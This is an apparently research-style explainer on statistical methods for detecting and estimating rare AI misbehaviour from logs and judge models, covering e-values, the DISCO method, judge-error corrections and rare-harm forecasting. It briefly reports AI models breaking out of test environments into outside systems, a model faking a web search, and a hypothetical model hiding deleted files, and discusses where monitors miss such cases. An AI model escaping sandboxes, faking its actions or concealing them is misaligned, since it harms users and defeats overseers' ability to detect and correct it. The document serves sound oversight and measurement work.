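They did need some, though, even though no detector ever scored the data it learned from, because the five tests aren't independent. An excess in the first part counts towards the result when that part is tested, and it also influences where the other four detectors look. A large enough fluctuation shows up in several parts, so all the detectors choose the same region, and adding up the five counts brings back most of the original error.

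Because this happens only with large fluctuations, a small test can miss it. Shyamsundar and colleagues found the effect with 100,000 simulated experiments, while an earlier study that concluded k-folding had no look-elsewhere effect used only 1,000. Shyamsundar and colleagues also tried adding random noise during training, which moved the error to smaller p-values but didn't remove it.

Grosso and colleagues regard full recalibration as the best method when it is feasible, because it gives correct p-values and still uses all the data. A 5σ claim, though, would require retraining the detector for each of about 10 million noise-only runs. They also say that nobody has established how much less sensitive splitting or k-folding is.

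Some log searches could get their noise-only runs by shuffling labels. Suppose an agent looks for any difference between a new model's transcripts and the old model's. If the two models behave identically, the labels "old" and "new" are interchangeable. The analyst can shuffle the labels repeatedly, each time having the agent search again from scratch and recording the strength of its best finding. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1%. Grosso and colleagues describe this method as exact for comparing two samples, provided the labels are interchangeable. They wouldn't be if the new model also had different users, which seems likely in practice.

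### Agents that look for patterns in a model

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, studied the same problem in AI models. Their team at Google DeepMind had AI agents look for patterns in the behaviour of another model, the target. Each agent had a limit of 400 to 900 queries to the target, depending on the task, and then had to submit a list of claimed patterns.

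Agents worked on five tasks. In the two text tasks, they looked for dishes for which the target writes a longer recipe in French than in English, and for topics on which it avoids hedging words. In the three image tasks, they looked for prompts that made the target draw cats of a particular colour, prompts that made it draw mostly right-handed people, and patterns that it could or couldn't complete as a mirror image.

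The team first tried five existing methods, none of which used a statistical test:

- In self-report, the agent simply asks the target to describe its own behaviour.
- In uniform probing, it spreads its queries evenly over a fixed set of categories.
- Repeated-sample probing covers fewer categories but asks each question more than once.
- In adaptive red-teaming, the agent writes unusual or adversarial queries and bases each batch on the answers to the last.
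- The investigator agent also works in rounds, and keeps a log of every query and answer.

The team checked each claimed pattern by sending the target 100 fresh queries and calculating a new p-value. If a claim is false, this p-value should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of the false claims will have p-values above 0.5. Very few true claims will, so doubling the number of claims with p-values above 0.5 estimates the number of false claims. If three out of ten claims have p-values above 0.5, about six of the ten are false.

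Madras and colleagues summarise the resulting false discovery rates as 0.4 to 0.95, though the range across task types is a little wider. The last two columns show the rates after the team added e-BH, a statistical filter.

| Method | Text | Images | Text, with e-BH | Images, with e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 93% | 67% | 1% | 19% |
| Uniform probing | 70% | 67% | 2% | 7% |
| Repeated-sample probing | 63% | 59% | 2% | 10% |
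| Adaptive red-teaming | 45% | 51% | 0% | 10% |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 53% | 2% | 10% |

The estimate can be too high when the target does the opposite of what the agent claimed. Such a claim nearly always has a p-value above 0.5, so the doubling counts it twice. For self-report on the hedging task, the estimate was 100%, whereas counting the claims that failed to reach a p-value of 0.05 gave 81%. On average, the two measures mostly agreed.

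Some of the false claims sound quite reasonable. In one self-report, the agent concluded that an image model would do badly at mirroring dense patterns, such as mazes and complex Chinese characters, but the model got 99 out of 100 right. Another claim, that the same model struggled with several letters or symbols stacked in a column, held up. The model got 70 out of 100 of those right, against a benchmark of 90%.

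### Measuring evidence as winnings

The filter uses e-values. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a nonnegative statistic that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis (that the pattern isn't there) is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, compares it to the winnings of someone who starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. A large e-value is evidence that the null hypothesis is false, because large winnings are unlikely in a fair game.

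Madras and colleagues give as an example of a null hypothesis that a model's summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words at most 20% of the time. A bettor who suspects that the true figure is 50% could multiply the stake by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, after each long summary and by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, after each short one. If exactly 20% are long, the average multiplier is

$$0.2\times 2.5+0.8\times 0.625 = 1$$

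so the game is fair. If seven of the first ten summaries are long, the bettor has $2.5^7\times 0.625^3$, or about 149 units.

If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of reaching $1/\alpha$ units is at most $\alpha$, so 149 units corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0067. The exact p-value for seven or more long summaries out of ten is 0.00086, nearly eight times smaller. If the assumptions behind the p-value are right, an e-value usually gives weaker evidence than a p-value from the same data.

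In return, the bettor can look at the results as often as they like, because the chance that the winnings *ever* reach $1/\alpha$ is also at most $\alpha$. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that checking an ordinary p-value repeatedly, and stopping when it falls below 5%, raises the false-alarm rate well above 5%. An agent that keeps probing whatever looks promising does something similar, so e-values are a natural choice for it.

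A p-value from one batch of queries can be turned into an e-value. Madras and colleagues use

$$E = \kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}$$

with $\kappa$ fixed in advance between 0 and 1. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.001 becomes an e-value of about 16. A second batch of fresh queries with the same p-value multiplies this by 16 again, to 250.

### The e-BH rule

e-BH, which Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced, is the Benjamini–Hochberg rule for e-values. The searcher ranks the $K$ e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest rank $k$ at which

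$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{K}{k\alpha}$$

and reports the first $k$ hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses and a target of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of 1,000. Two findings need 500 each, and ten need only 100 each.

Unlike the original rule, e-BH needs no assumption about how the tests depend on each other. This matters for agents, whose hypotheses are often variations on one idea. The proof is short. If the searcher reports $k$ findings, each false one adds $1/k$ to the false share of the list. Every reported e-value is at least $K/(k\alpha)$, so $1/k$ is at most $\alpha e/K$. Adding up over the false hypotheses gives

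$$\text{false share} \le \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{\text{false}} e$$

Each e-value in the sum has an average of at most 1, and there are at most $K$ of them, so the average false share is at most $\alpha$. This holds even if the e-values are dependent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) points out that the searcher may report any set of $k$ findings, as long as each meets the limit for a list of that length. No such result holds for p-values. For example, a developer with ten findings could publish only the five most serious, but each would then need an e-value of 200 instead of 100.

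Madras and colleagues added e-BH to the five existing methods. They gave the agent half of the query budget to propose patterns and spent the other half on fresh queries to test those patterns. They then converted the results to e-values and applied e-BH with a target false discovery rate of 10%. The rates fell sharply, as the table shows, but the rate for self-report on the image tasks stayed well above the target. The researchers suspect that some of the agents' hypotheses were too vague to test properly, which no statistical rule can fix.

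On average, the methods lost 36% of their true discoveries. Some of that loss must come from having half as many queries for exploration, rather than from e-BH itself. The tradeoff looks good for the investigator agent on text tasks. Without e-BH, it reported an average of 7.5 patterns per run, of which 4.0 passed the check. With e-BH, it reported 3.2, of which 3.0 passed, so e-BH removed more than three doubtful patterns per run at the loss of one true one.

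### How DISCO avoids fixing the number of hypotheses

e-BH needs $K$ in advance, and an agent doesn't know how many hypotheses it will test. With 900 queries in batches of 30, it could test up to 30, so a careful searcher sets $K$ to 30. If the agent then tests only ten, a single finding still needs an e-value of 300, when 100 would have been enough for ten.

Setting the limit afterwards from $K$, the actual number of hypotheses tried, is unsafe because $K$ can depend on luck. Suppose an agent tries new hypotheses until one gets a high e-value by chance, then spends its remaining queries on that one. $K$ will be small in exactly the runs where a false hypothesis looks good, which lowers the limit in those runs and makes a false alarm more likely. The proof above also fails, because it treats $K$ as a fixed number.

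DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, largely hides the evidence from the part of the system that decides what to test next. It works as follows:

1. A selector agent proposes a new hypothesis or picks an old one to test again. It sees the earlier hypotheses, how many batches each has had, and whether the evidence for each is weak, moderate or strong. It never sees the target's answers.
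2. If the hypothesis is new, another agent chooses the statistical test before anyone sends a query. The choice is final.
3. An agent with no memory of earlier rounds writes a fresh batch of queries.
4. The target answers, and the system converts the batch's p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into the running total for that hypothesis.
5. Testing of a hypothesis ends for good when its e-value reaches 50, when it falls below 0.99, or after three batches.
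6. When the queries run out, the system applies e-BH with $K$ equal to the number of hypotheses it actually tested.

A little information still gets through, so the guarantee needs an adjustment. In the simplest version,

$$\text{FDR} \le \alpha E_A+\bar K P_H$$

where $\bar K$ is the largest possible number of hypotheses, $P_H$ is the chance that a false hypothesis reaches the upper stopping level, and $E_A$ is the largest average e-value of a false hypothesis that hasn't reached it. For a target of 5%, up to 30 hypotheses and a stopping level of 200, one of the paper's examples has $E_A = 1.00$ and $P_H = 0.00006$, which gives a limit of 5.2%. Another example, with a stopping level of 50 and more aggressive betting, gives 12%. The experiments used a version that takes account of what happened in the completed run, and its guarantee held with a probability of about 97% on average.

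The team compared DISCO with two similar methods, all set to an error level of 10%. One fixed $K$ in advance. The other reported any hypothesis whose e-value reached $1/\alpha$, regardless of the length of the list. This rule limits the chance of error for each hypothesis separately.

| Method | True findings per run, text | True findings per run, images |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2.4 |
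| $K$ fixed in advance | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Separate limit for each hypothesis | 7.9 | 5.9 |

DISCO found over 60% more true patterns than the version with a fixed $K$, and its estimated false discovery rate was about 1% or less, far below the 10% limit. But on the mirror-image task, every method found about one true pattern per run or fewer, and the investigator agent with e-BH did slightly better than DISCO.

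The DISCO figures average two versions, one of which gave the selector the exact e-values and the target's answers, potentially weakening the guarantee. On the text tasks, that version found 5.3 true patterns per run, compared with 8.9 for the restricted version, so withholding this information didn't seem to hurt the search, at least on these tasks.

The last row of the table doesn't quite fit the theory, since a method with no control of the false discovery rate did about as well as DISCO and also had an estimated rate of about 1%. In a separate simulation where real patterns were sparse, that method found more of them than DISCO did, but its false discovery rate exceeded the permitted level. The base rate of true hypotheses probably explains the difference. If 900 out of 1,000 hypotheses are true, a 10% limit on the chance of a false alarm for each one allows at most 10 false findings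 on average. If only 10 are true, the same limit allows up to 99, which could far outnumber the true findings. An agent that looks for rare harms is much closer to the second case.

### What fresh queries can't settle

None of the five tasks involved harm, and all the patterns were common enough to show up in a few dozen queries. Suppose a model does something harmful in one out of 100,000 conversations of a certain kind. A batch of 100 fresh queries would have a 99.9% chance of not including it. A searcher would need about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while DISCO's agents had at most 900 queries.

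A pattern can also replicate without being true. The same agent model proposed the patterns, wrote the queries for the check, and built the automatic graders that scored the answers. If a grader mis-scores a certain kind of answer, it will probably do so again, and the false pattern will replicate. Madras and colleagues also warn that a pattern might hold only for queries written in a particular way.

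DISCO assumes that each new query gets a fresh answer, which is true of a model that can still be queried but not of a stored log, because no more transcripts can be drawn from the period it covers. An analyst can explore half of the log and test the resulting patterns on the other half, as the physicists did, but only if nobody has already looked at the second half. Near-copies of a transcript also have to stay in the same half, or the test data will repeat the noise that suggested the pattern.

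Splitting the data can't help with something that happened once, because a single event falls in only one half. If a log contains one transcript in which a model deleted a user's files and hid the deletion, outside records may prove that it happened. But an analyst can't establish from the log alone that the model tends to do this when, for example, a user is close to a deadline. The analyst noticed the deadline only because of the deletion, and the log has no second case to check the idea against.

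Rerunning the model can help if the developer still has the same version and can restore the files and tools as they were. The developer returns to a point just before the act, lets the model continue 100 times, and counts how often it repeats the act. Anthropic did something similar with one of its cybersecurity incidents. A developer can also remove the deadline, run the model another 100 times, and compare the two counts. Each run is a new sample from the model, so e-values and e-BH apply as they did in the experiments.

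The developer has to leave the original act out of the count, because it is the reason they chose that transcript. If a model misbehaves 1% of the time in some situation, and a log contains 1,000 such situations, about ten transcripts will show the misbehaviour. A developer who picks one of the ten and reruns it 100 times should expect to see the misbehaviour in about one of the reruns. Reruns also measure only what the model does in that situation, not how often the situation comes up or how many similar acts the judge missed.

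## Estimating how common a harm is when the judge makes mistakes

Estimating how common a harm is takes more than a confirmed event or a set of reruns. The share of transcripts that the judge flags is a starting point, but it includes false alarms and leaves out the harm that the judge missed. A simple formula corrects for both kinds of mistake. When the harm is rare, the result depends almost entirely on how accurately the judge's false-positive rate was measured.

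### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Take a harm with prevalence $\pi$ and a judge with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$. Harmful transcripts add $\pi r$ to the flagged share $s$, and harmless ones add $(1-\pi)f$:

$$s = \pi r + (1-\pi)f$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{s-f}{r-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator subtracts the expected false alarms, and the denominator adjusts for missed cases.

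Suppose a log of one million transcripts contains 100 harmful ones, a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. The judge has a recall $r$ of 90% and a false-positive rate $f$ of 1 in 1,000, so it flags 90 harmful transcripts and about 1,000 harmless ones. The flagged share is 0.109%, about 11 times the true prevalence. With the right values of $r$ and $f$, the formula recovers the true prevalence. The other rows show the results when one of the two values is wrong.

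| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed recall | Estimated prevalence, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% (correct) | 90% (correct) | 1.0 |
| 0.09% | 90% | 2.1 |
| 0.11% | 90% | −0.1 |
| 0.10% | 80% | 1.1 |
| 0.10% | 45% | 2.0 |

A 10% error in the false-positive rate either doubles the estimate or pushes it below zero. The developer would have to assume roughly half the true recall to double the estimate.

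Errors of 10% are hard to avoid. To measure $f$, people have to check harmless transcripts and count how many the judge flags. If they check 100,000, they should expect about 100 false flags, give or take 10 by chance alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate, which in the notation used here is

$$\frac{1}{(r-f)^2}\left[\frac{s(1-s)}{n}+\frac{(1-\pi)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}+\frac{\pi^2 r(1-r)}{m_1}\right]$$

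where $n$ is the size of the log, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful transcripts that people have checked. The factor $\pi^2$ makes the recall term tiny for a rare harm, so the false-positive term dominates. Even with an unlimited log, people would have to check about 3 million harmless transcripts to bring the typical error down to 20% of the true prevalence.

They could estimate the prevalence more precisely by having people read transcripts directly, without the judge. Among 100,000 transcripts chosen at random, readers should find about ten harmful ones, give or take three, which gives the prevalence to within about a third. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than direct reading. For a rare harm and a recall of 90%, the false-positive rate must be below about 0.7 times the prevalence. In the worked case, the false-positive rate is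 ten times the prevalence.

A third option is to read the flags. In the worked case, someone who reads all 1,090 will confirm 90, and dividing by the recall of 90% gives 100 harmful transcripts. In a much larger log, a random sample of 1,000 flags would give the precision to within about 10%, and then

$$\pi = \frac{s\times\text{precision}}{r}$$

The false-positive rate no longer appears in the estimate. This works only if readers can recognise the harm and have permission to look, and they often don't have permission to read users' private conversations.

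### How the correction performs in tests

Lee and colleagues tested the formula on simulated judges that accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy, with 1,000 answers to score and 200 checked by people. The 95% confidence intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

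They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals for six models contained the true win rate between 95% and 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. That width is tolerable for a win rate near 50% but useless for a harm that occurs 0.01% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on this benchmark was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labelling alone.

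Classifier errors are much easier to correct for when the problem is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that a classifier found security vulnerabilities in 26.1% of add-on "skills" for AI agents. The researchers measured its false-positive rate on only 137 harmless skills, and correcting for the classifier's errors changed the estimate to 26.5%. That sample would be too small for estimating a rare harm. Even if the classifier had flagged none of the 137, its false-positive rate could still have been about 2%, which is 200 times a prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

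The Rogan–Gladen formula allows the checked set to have a different prevalence from the log, because $r$ and $f$ describe the judge's behaviour on harmful and harmless transcripts separately. A developer can therefore calibrate a judge on a set that is half harmful. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where several other correction methods became biased.

The judge must still behave the same way in both places, and often it won't. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a judge's quality by $r-f$ and found that it could vary greatly with the model being graded. On a set of biology questions, one judge's $r-f$ was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Using a single calibration for both models could make the better model appear clearly worse. In simulations, a shared calibration sometimes gave a larger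 error than no correction.

When harms are rare, a much smaller change is enough to distort the estimate. If a new model's harmless transcripts set off the judge 0.12% of the time instead of 0.10%, using the old calibration raises the estimate in the worked case from 1.0 to 3.2 per 10,000, even if the new model does no more harm.

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected share. They apply the formula when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the labeller disagrees with people enough to look like a real trend. To estimate $r$ and $f$, they have people check items from the same weighted sample they use to measure prevalence, because a convenient test set could contain easier material. They also distrust sudden increases, because when a violation is rare, the labeller's mistakes mostly raise the figure. When an increase triggers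 an alert, they relabel the same items and send the most influential ones to experts.

### Measuring what the judge misses

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored transaction-handling agents with a recall of about 20%. The judge flagged nothing in one dataset. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true prevalence.

That would be too strong if the judge's misses were independent. A judge with 20% recall would then flag at least one of 14 harmful transcripts in a log 96% of the time. But a judge that can't recognise one type of failure will miss every example of it, whether the log contains 14 or 14,000.

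To measure the judge's recall, a developer needs transcripts known to be harmful. Measuring a recall of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 36 of them. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, people would have to read roughly 360,000 transcripts to find that many. It takes much less work to write harmful transcripts, or have a model generate them, and count how many the judge flags. Gravitational-wave researchers do the same with injections, which are simulated signals added to detector data.

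Planted transcripts may be easier to find than real ones. Whoever writes them probably works from the same description of the harm as the judge, so they will tend to be clear examples. Reusing old cases has a similar problem, because they include only the ones an earlier search found. In either case, the measured recall will be too high and the estimated prevalence too low. If the judge finds 90% of planted transcripts but only 30% of real ones, 90 confirmed flags will give an estimate of 100 harmful transcripts when there are about 300.

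Models can tell artificial transcripts from real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Test transcripts therefore differ from real traffic in ways a judge could pick up, though this doesn't show that the harm in them is easier to detect.

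A more realistic method is to take a real conversation and have a model write the next reply. Williams and colleagues found that transcripts made this way looked like tests about as rarely as real conversations did. Coding agents are harder to imitate, because their tool calls depend on files and services outside the transcript. The researchers had another model invent the tool results, then asked a third to pick the real transcript from a pair. The third model mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. The researchers used the method to forecast misbehaviour, but a developer could also use it to plant harmful transcripts.

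Another check is to read a random sample of the transcripts that the judge didn't flag. In the worked case, ten of the unflagged transcripts are harmful, or about one in 100,000, so a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. Finding none would be consistent with up to about 300 missed cases, so recall could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. That is enough to rule out thousands of missed cases, but not to confirm a recall of 90%.

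Reading more of the transcripts that seem risky improves the estimate. If a reader samples one in four of the transcripts that scored just below the threshold, each harmful one found there counts as four. Dobi and colleagues sample this way, choosing items more often if they have many views or a high score from a separate risk model. Every item has some chance of selection, whatever its score. In three policy areas, their samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

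Weighted sampling can also favour high scores too strongly. In simulations, a moderate preference for high scores narrowed the uncertainty by 46%, but a very steep preference made the uncertainty 2.9 times as wide as the moderate preference did. With steep weights, the sample rarely includes a low-scoring violation, and each one that does appear has a large effect on the estimate. Weighted sampling therefore works well for harms that the risk model partly detects, but much less well for harms that it misses entirely.

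### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how often signs of three kinds of mental-health risk appear in real conversations. OpenAI worked with clinicians to write detailed guides to the signs of each risk, and used the guides to make these estimates.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
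|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. If ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, 0.07% of them is about 560,000 people.

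OpenAI calls this an initial analysis and warns that the numbers may change materially, because small differences in measurement matter a great deal for such rare events. A footnote adds that detecting a useful share of cases means tolerating some false positives. But the announcement doesn't report recall, a false-positive rate or a margin of error. A false-positive rate of 0.005% per message would be excellent by most standards, yet false positives would still make up half of the messages counted in the psychosis and mania category.

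The user figures may also contain a look-elsewhere effect. OpenAI doesn't explain how it gets from flagged messages to a count of users. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, someone who sends 30 messages a week gives the system 30 chances to make a mistake. At a false-positive rate of 0.001% per message, it would wrongly count about 0.03% of such users, nearly half of the published 0.07%.

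OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were acceptable. This agreement rate doesn't measure how well anyone can recognise an emergency from a transcript.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) published more about their method. They studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over their personal decisions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each type of risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

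The most common severe risk was "reality distortion potential", at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. An example is a model that confirms a user's belief in a government plot against them. This rate measures potential harm. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations (confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), though people don't always return to the chat to report what happened next.

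With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error could change the estimated 0.076% rate of severe cases by only about 6% of its value in either direction. The judge's mistakes could change it much more. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the judge's ratings were within one severity level of a human rating, but by that measure, a moderate case rated severe counts as agreement. A false-positive rate of just 0.04% would account for more than half of the severe cases. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, people would need to check about 7,500 conversations that aren't severe and find that the judge rated none of them severe.

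Missed cases probably affect the estimate less than false alarms do. The first stage kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating, so correcting for that loss alone would raise 0.076% to about 0.085%. The flagged share divided by recall is an upper limit on prevalence, because false alarms can only inflate the flagged share. If the two stages together had a recall of 80%, the true figure would be at most 0.095%. Without a measured false-positive rate, we can't set a similar lower limit.

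The study also had clear false positives. One category, "authority projection", was meant to cover users who treat the AI as a superior. But in summaries of 539 flagged conversations, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with users making the AI call them "Master". The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise. Rates rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or users had become more willing to confide.

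### Forecasting rates before a release

Before a release, there is no log of the new model's conversations to scan. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and used a judge to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they ran the same judge on real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

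Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For misbehaviour that both the simulation and OpenAI's usual tests covered, and whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. The usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, 21 times lower than the measured rate of 35.2.

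These tests compare one set of judge results with another, so they can't reveal mistakes that the judge makes in both. If most flags were false both before and after the release, a forecast could still match the measurement perfectly. Williams and colleagues also point out that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million.

### Forecasting harms too rare to appear in a test

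Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare harmful answers from a few hundred queries. A query that nearly always gets a refusal may still get a harmful answer once in a million tries. They call the chance of a harmful answer, $p$, the query's elicitation probability. They can measure it even if no harmful answer appears in the test. For a specific harmful answer, the model's word probabilities give $p$ directly.

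They convert each probability to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share eventually falls in a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi+b$$

The slope $a$ is negative. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is the point where $S = 1/n$:

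$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n+b}{a}$$

In terms of the original probabilities, $-\ln p_n$ follows a power law in $n$. In this invented example, it halves with every tenfold increase in queries:

| Queries, $n$ | $-\ln p_n$ | Expected highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly produce no harmful answer, but the line predicts that a deployment of 100,000 queries would include one that produces a harmful answer in one of every seven attempts.

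Jones and colleagues tested the rule on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For the average to be that high, the errors in the other 28% of forecasts must have averaged at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were off by a factor of thousands. Misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

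The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 0.1% over a thousand queries and 63% over a million. The same formula describes the look-elsewhere effect, but here the extra trials produce real harm. A log ten times the size of the one in the worked case would produce about 900 correct flags and 10,000 false ones, so the judge's precision would stay at 8%. But scanning the original log again with reworded instructions could add any number of false alarms and at most ten correct flags, for the harmful transcripts the judge had missed.

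Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source and predicted at most three orders of magnitude ahead. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a successful forecast from 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to the other 70%. But the set consisted of 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each. Unless the researchers kept all paraphrases of a question on the same side of the split, most queries in the 70% were near-copies of queries in the 30%.

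Forecasts were less accurate in a harder test by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They measured the probability that a model's reply to a real user prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

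Schwarzer and Niekum identify two ways this can happen. The true tail may be heavier than the straight line, which is also why a Gaussian noise model fails. Or the deployment may contain a rare type of prompt that the test set lacked, in which case the highest test scores carry little information about it. A better forecasting formula can't supply that information, so they instead trained the model until its highest scores lay closer to the line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2.

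## What scans of very large logs have found

Anthropic and OpenAI have each scanned millions of records of their own models' work for serious misbehaviour, and both found very little. How reassuring this result is depends on how much misbehaviour the scans would have missed and which records they left out.

### Anthropic's searches

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This led Anthropic to start reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July. It stopped running the tests the same day, and by 24 July it had found the three incidents described earlier, which it published on 30 July.

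That search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. Transcripts that the search missed, from other runs with internet access, were found in August while staff were assembling material for METR to review. They contained the fourth incident, which dates from January, about three months before any in the July report.

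Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with transcripts from training environments, subagents (helpers to which a model delegates work), and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A filter selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, for Claude to review.

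| Search | Transcripts | Incidents | Runs involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July review | 141,006 | 3 | 6 |
| Missed batch, August | not published | 1 | 1 |
| Wider scan | about 481 million | the same 4 | 7 |

The wider scan found no other case of similar or greater severity, though that doesn't rule out less severe ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a separate scan of recent internal tests. That scan found that models had used various faults in the sealed test environments, but none of these led to a break-in to outside systems.

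Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Among the 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, the rate is one in 1.3 million, and in the July review alone it is six in 141,006, or one in 23,500. These rates mix runs with very different opportunities to do harm, and all seven runs came from tests that one partner company had built.

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling can catch common problems but is likely to miss single events. If the sample had covered 10% of runs (Anthropic doesn't give the share), it would have had a 52% chance of including at least one of the seven runs. Three of the four incidents were single runs, and a 10% sample would have a 90% chance of missing each one.

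### How many false flags Claude's review could produce

The filter passed 1.9% of the transcripts, still far more than people could read. If Claude wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000, it would have raised about 9,200 false flags alongside seven true ones. At ten minutes each, reading them would have taken about 1,500 hours. For half of the flags to be true, Claude's false-positive rate would have to be about one in 1.3 million.

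Without the filter, a judge with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 would have produced about 481,000 false flags. The filter cuts that number about 52-fold if the judge's false-positive rate stays the same, but that rate probably rises because the filter keeps the harmless transcripts that look most like the incidents.

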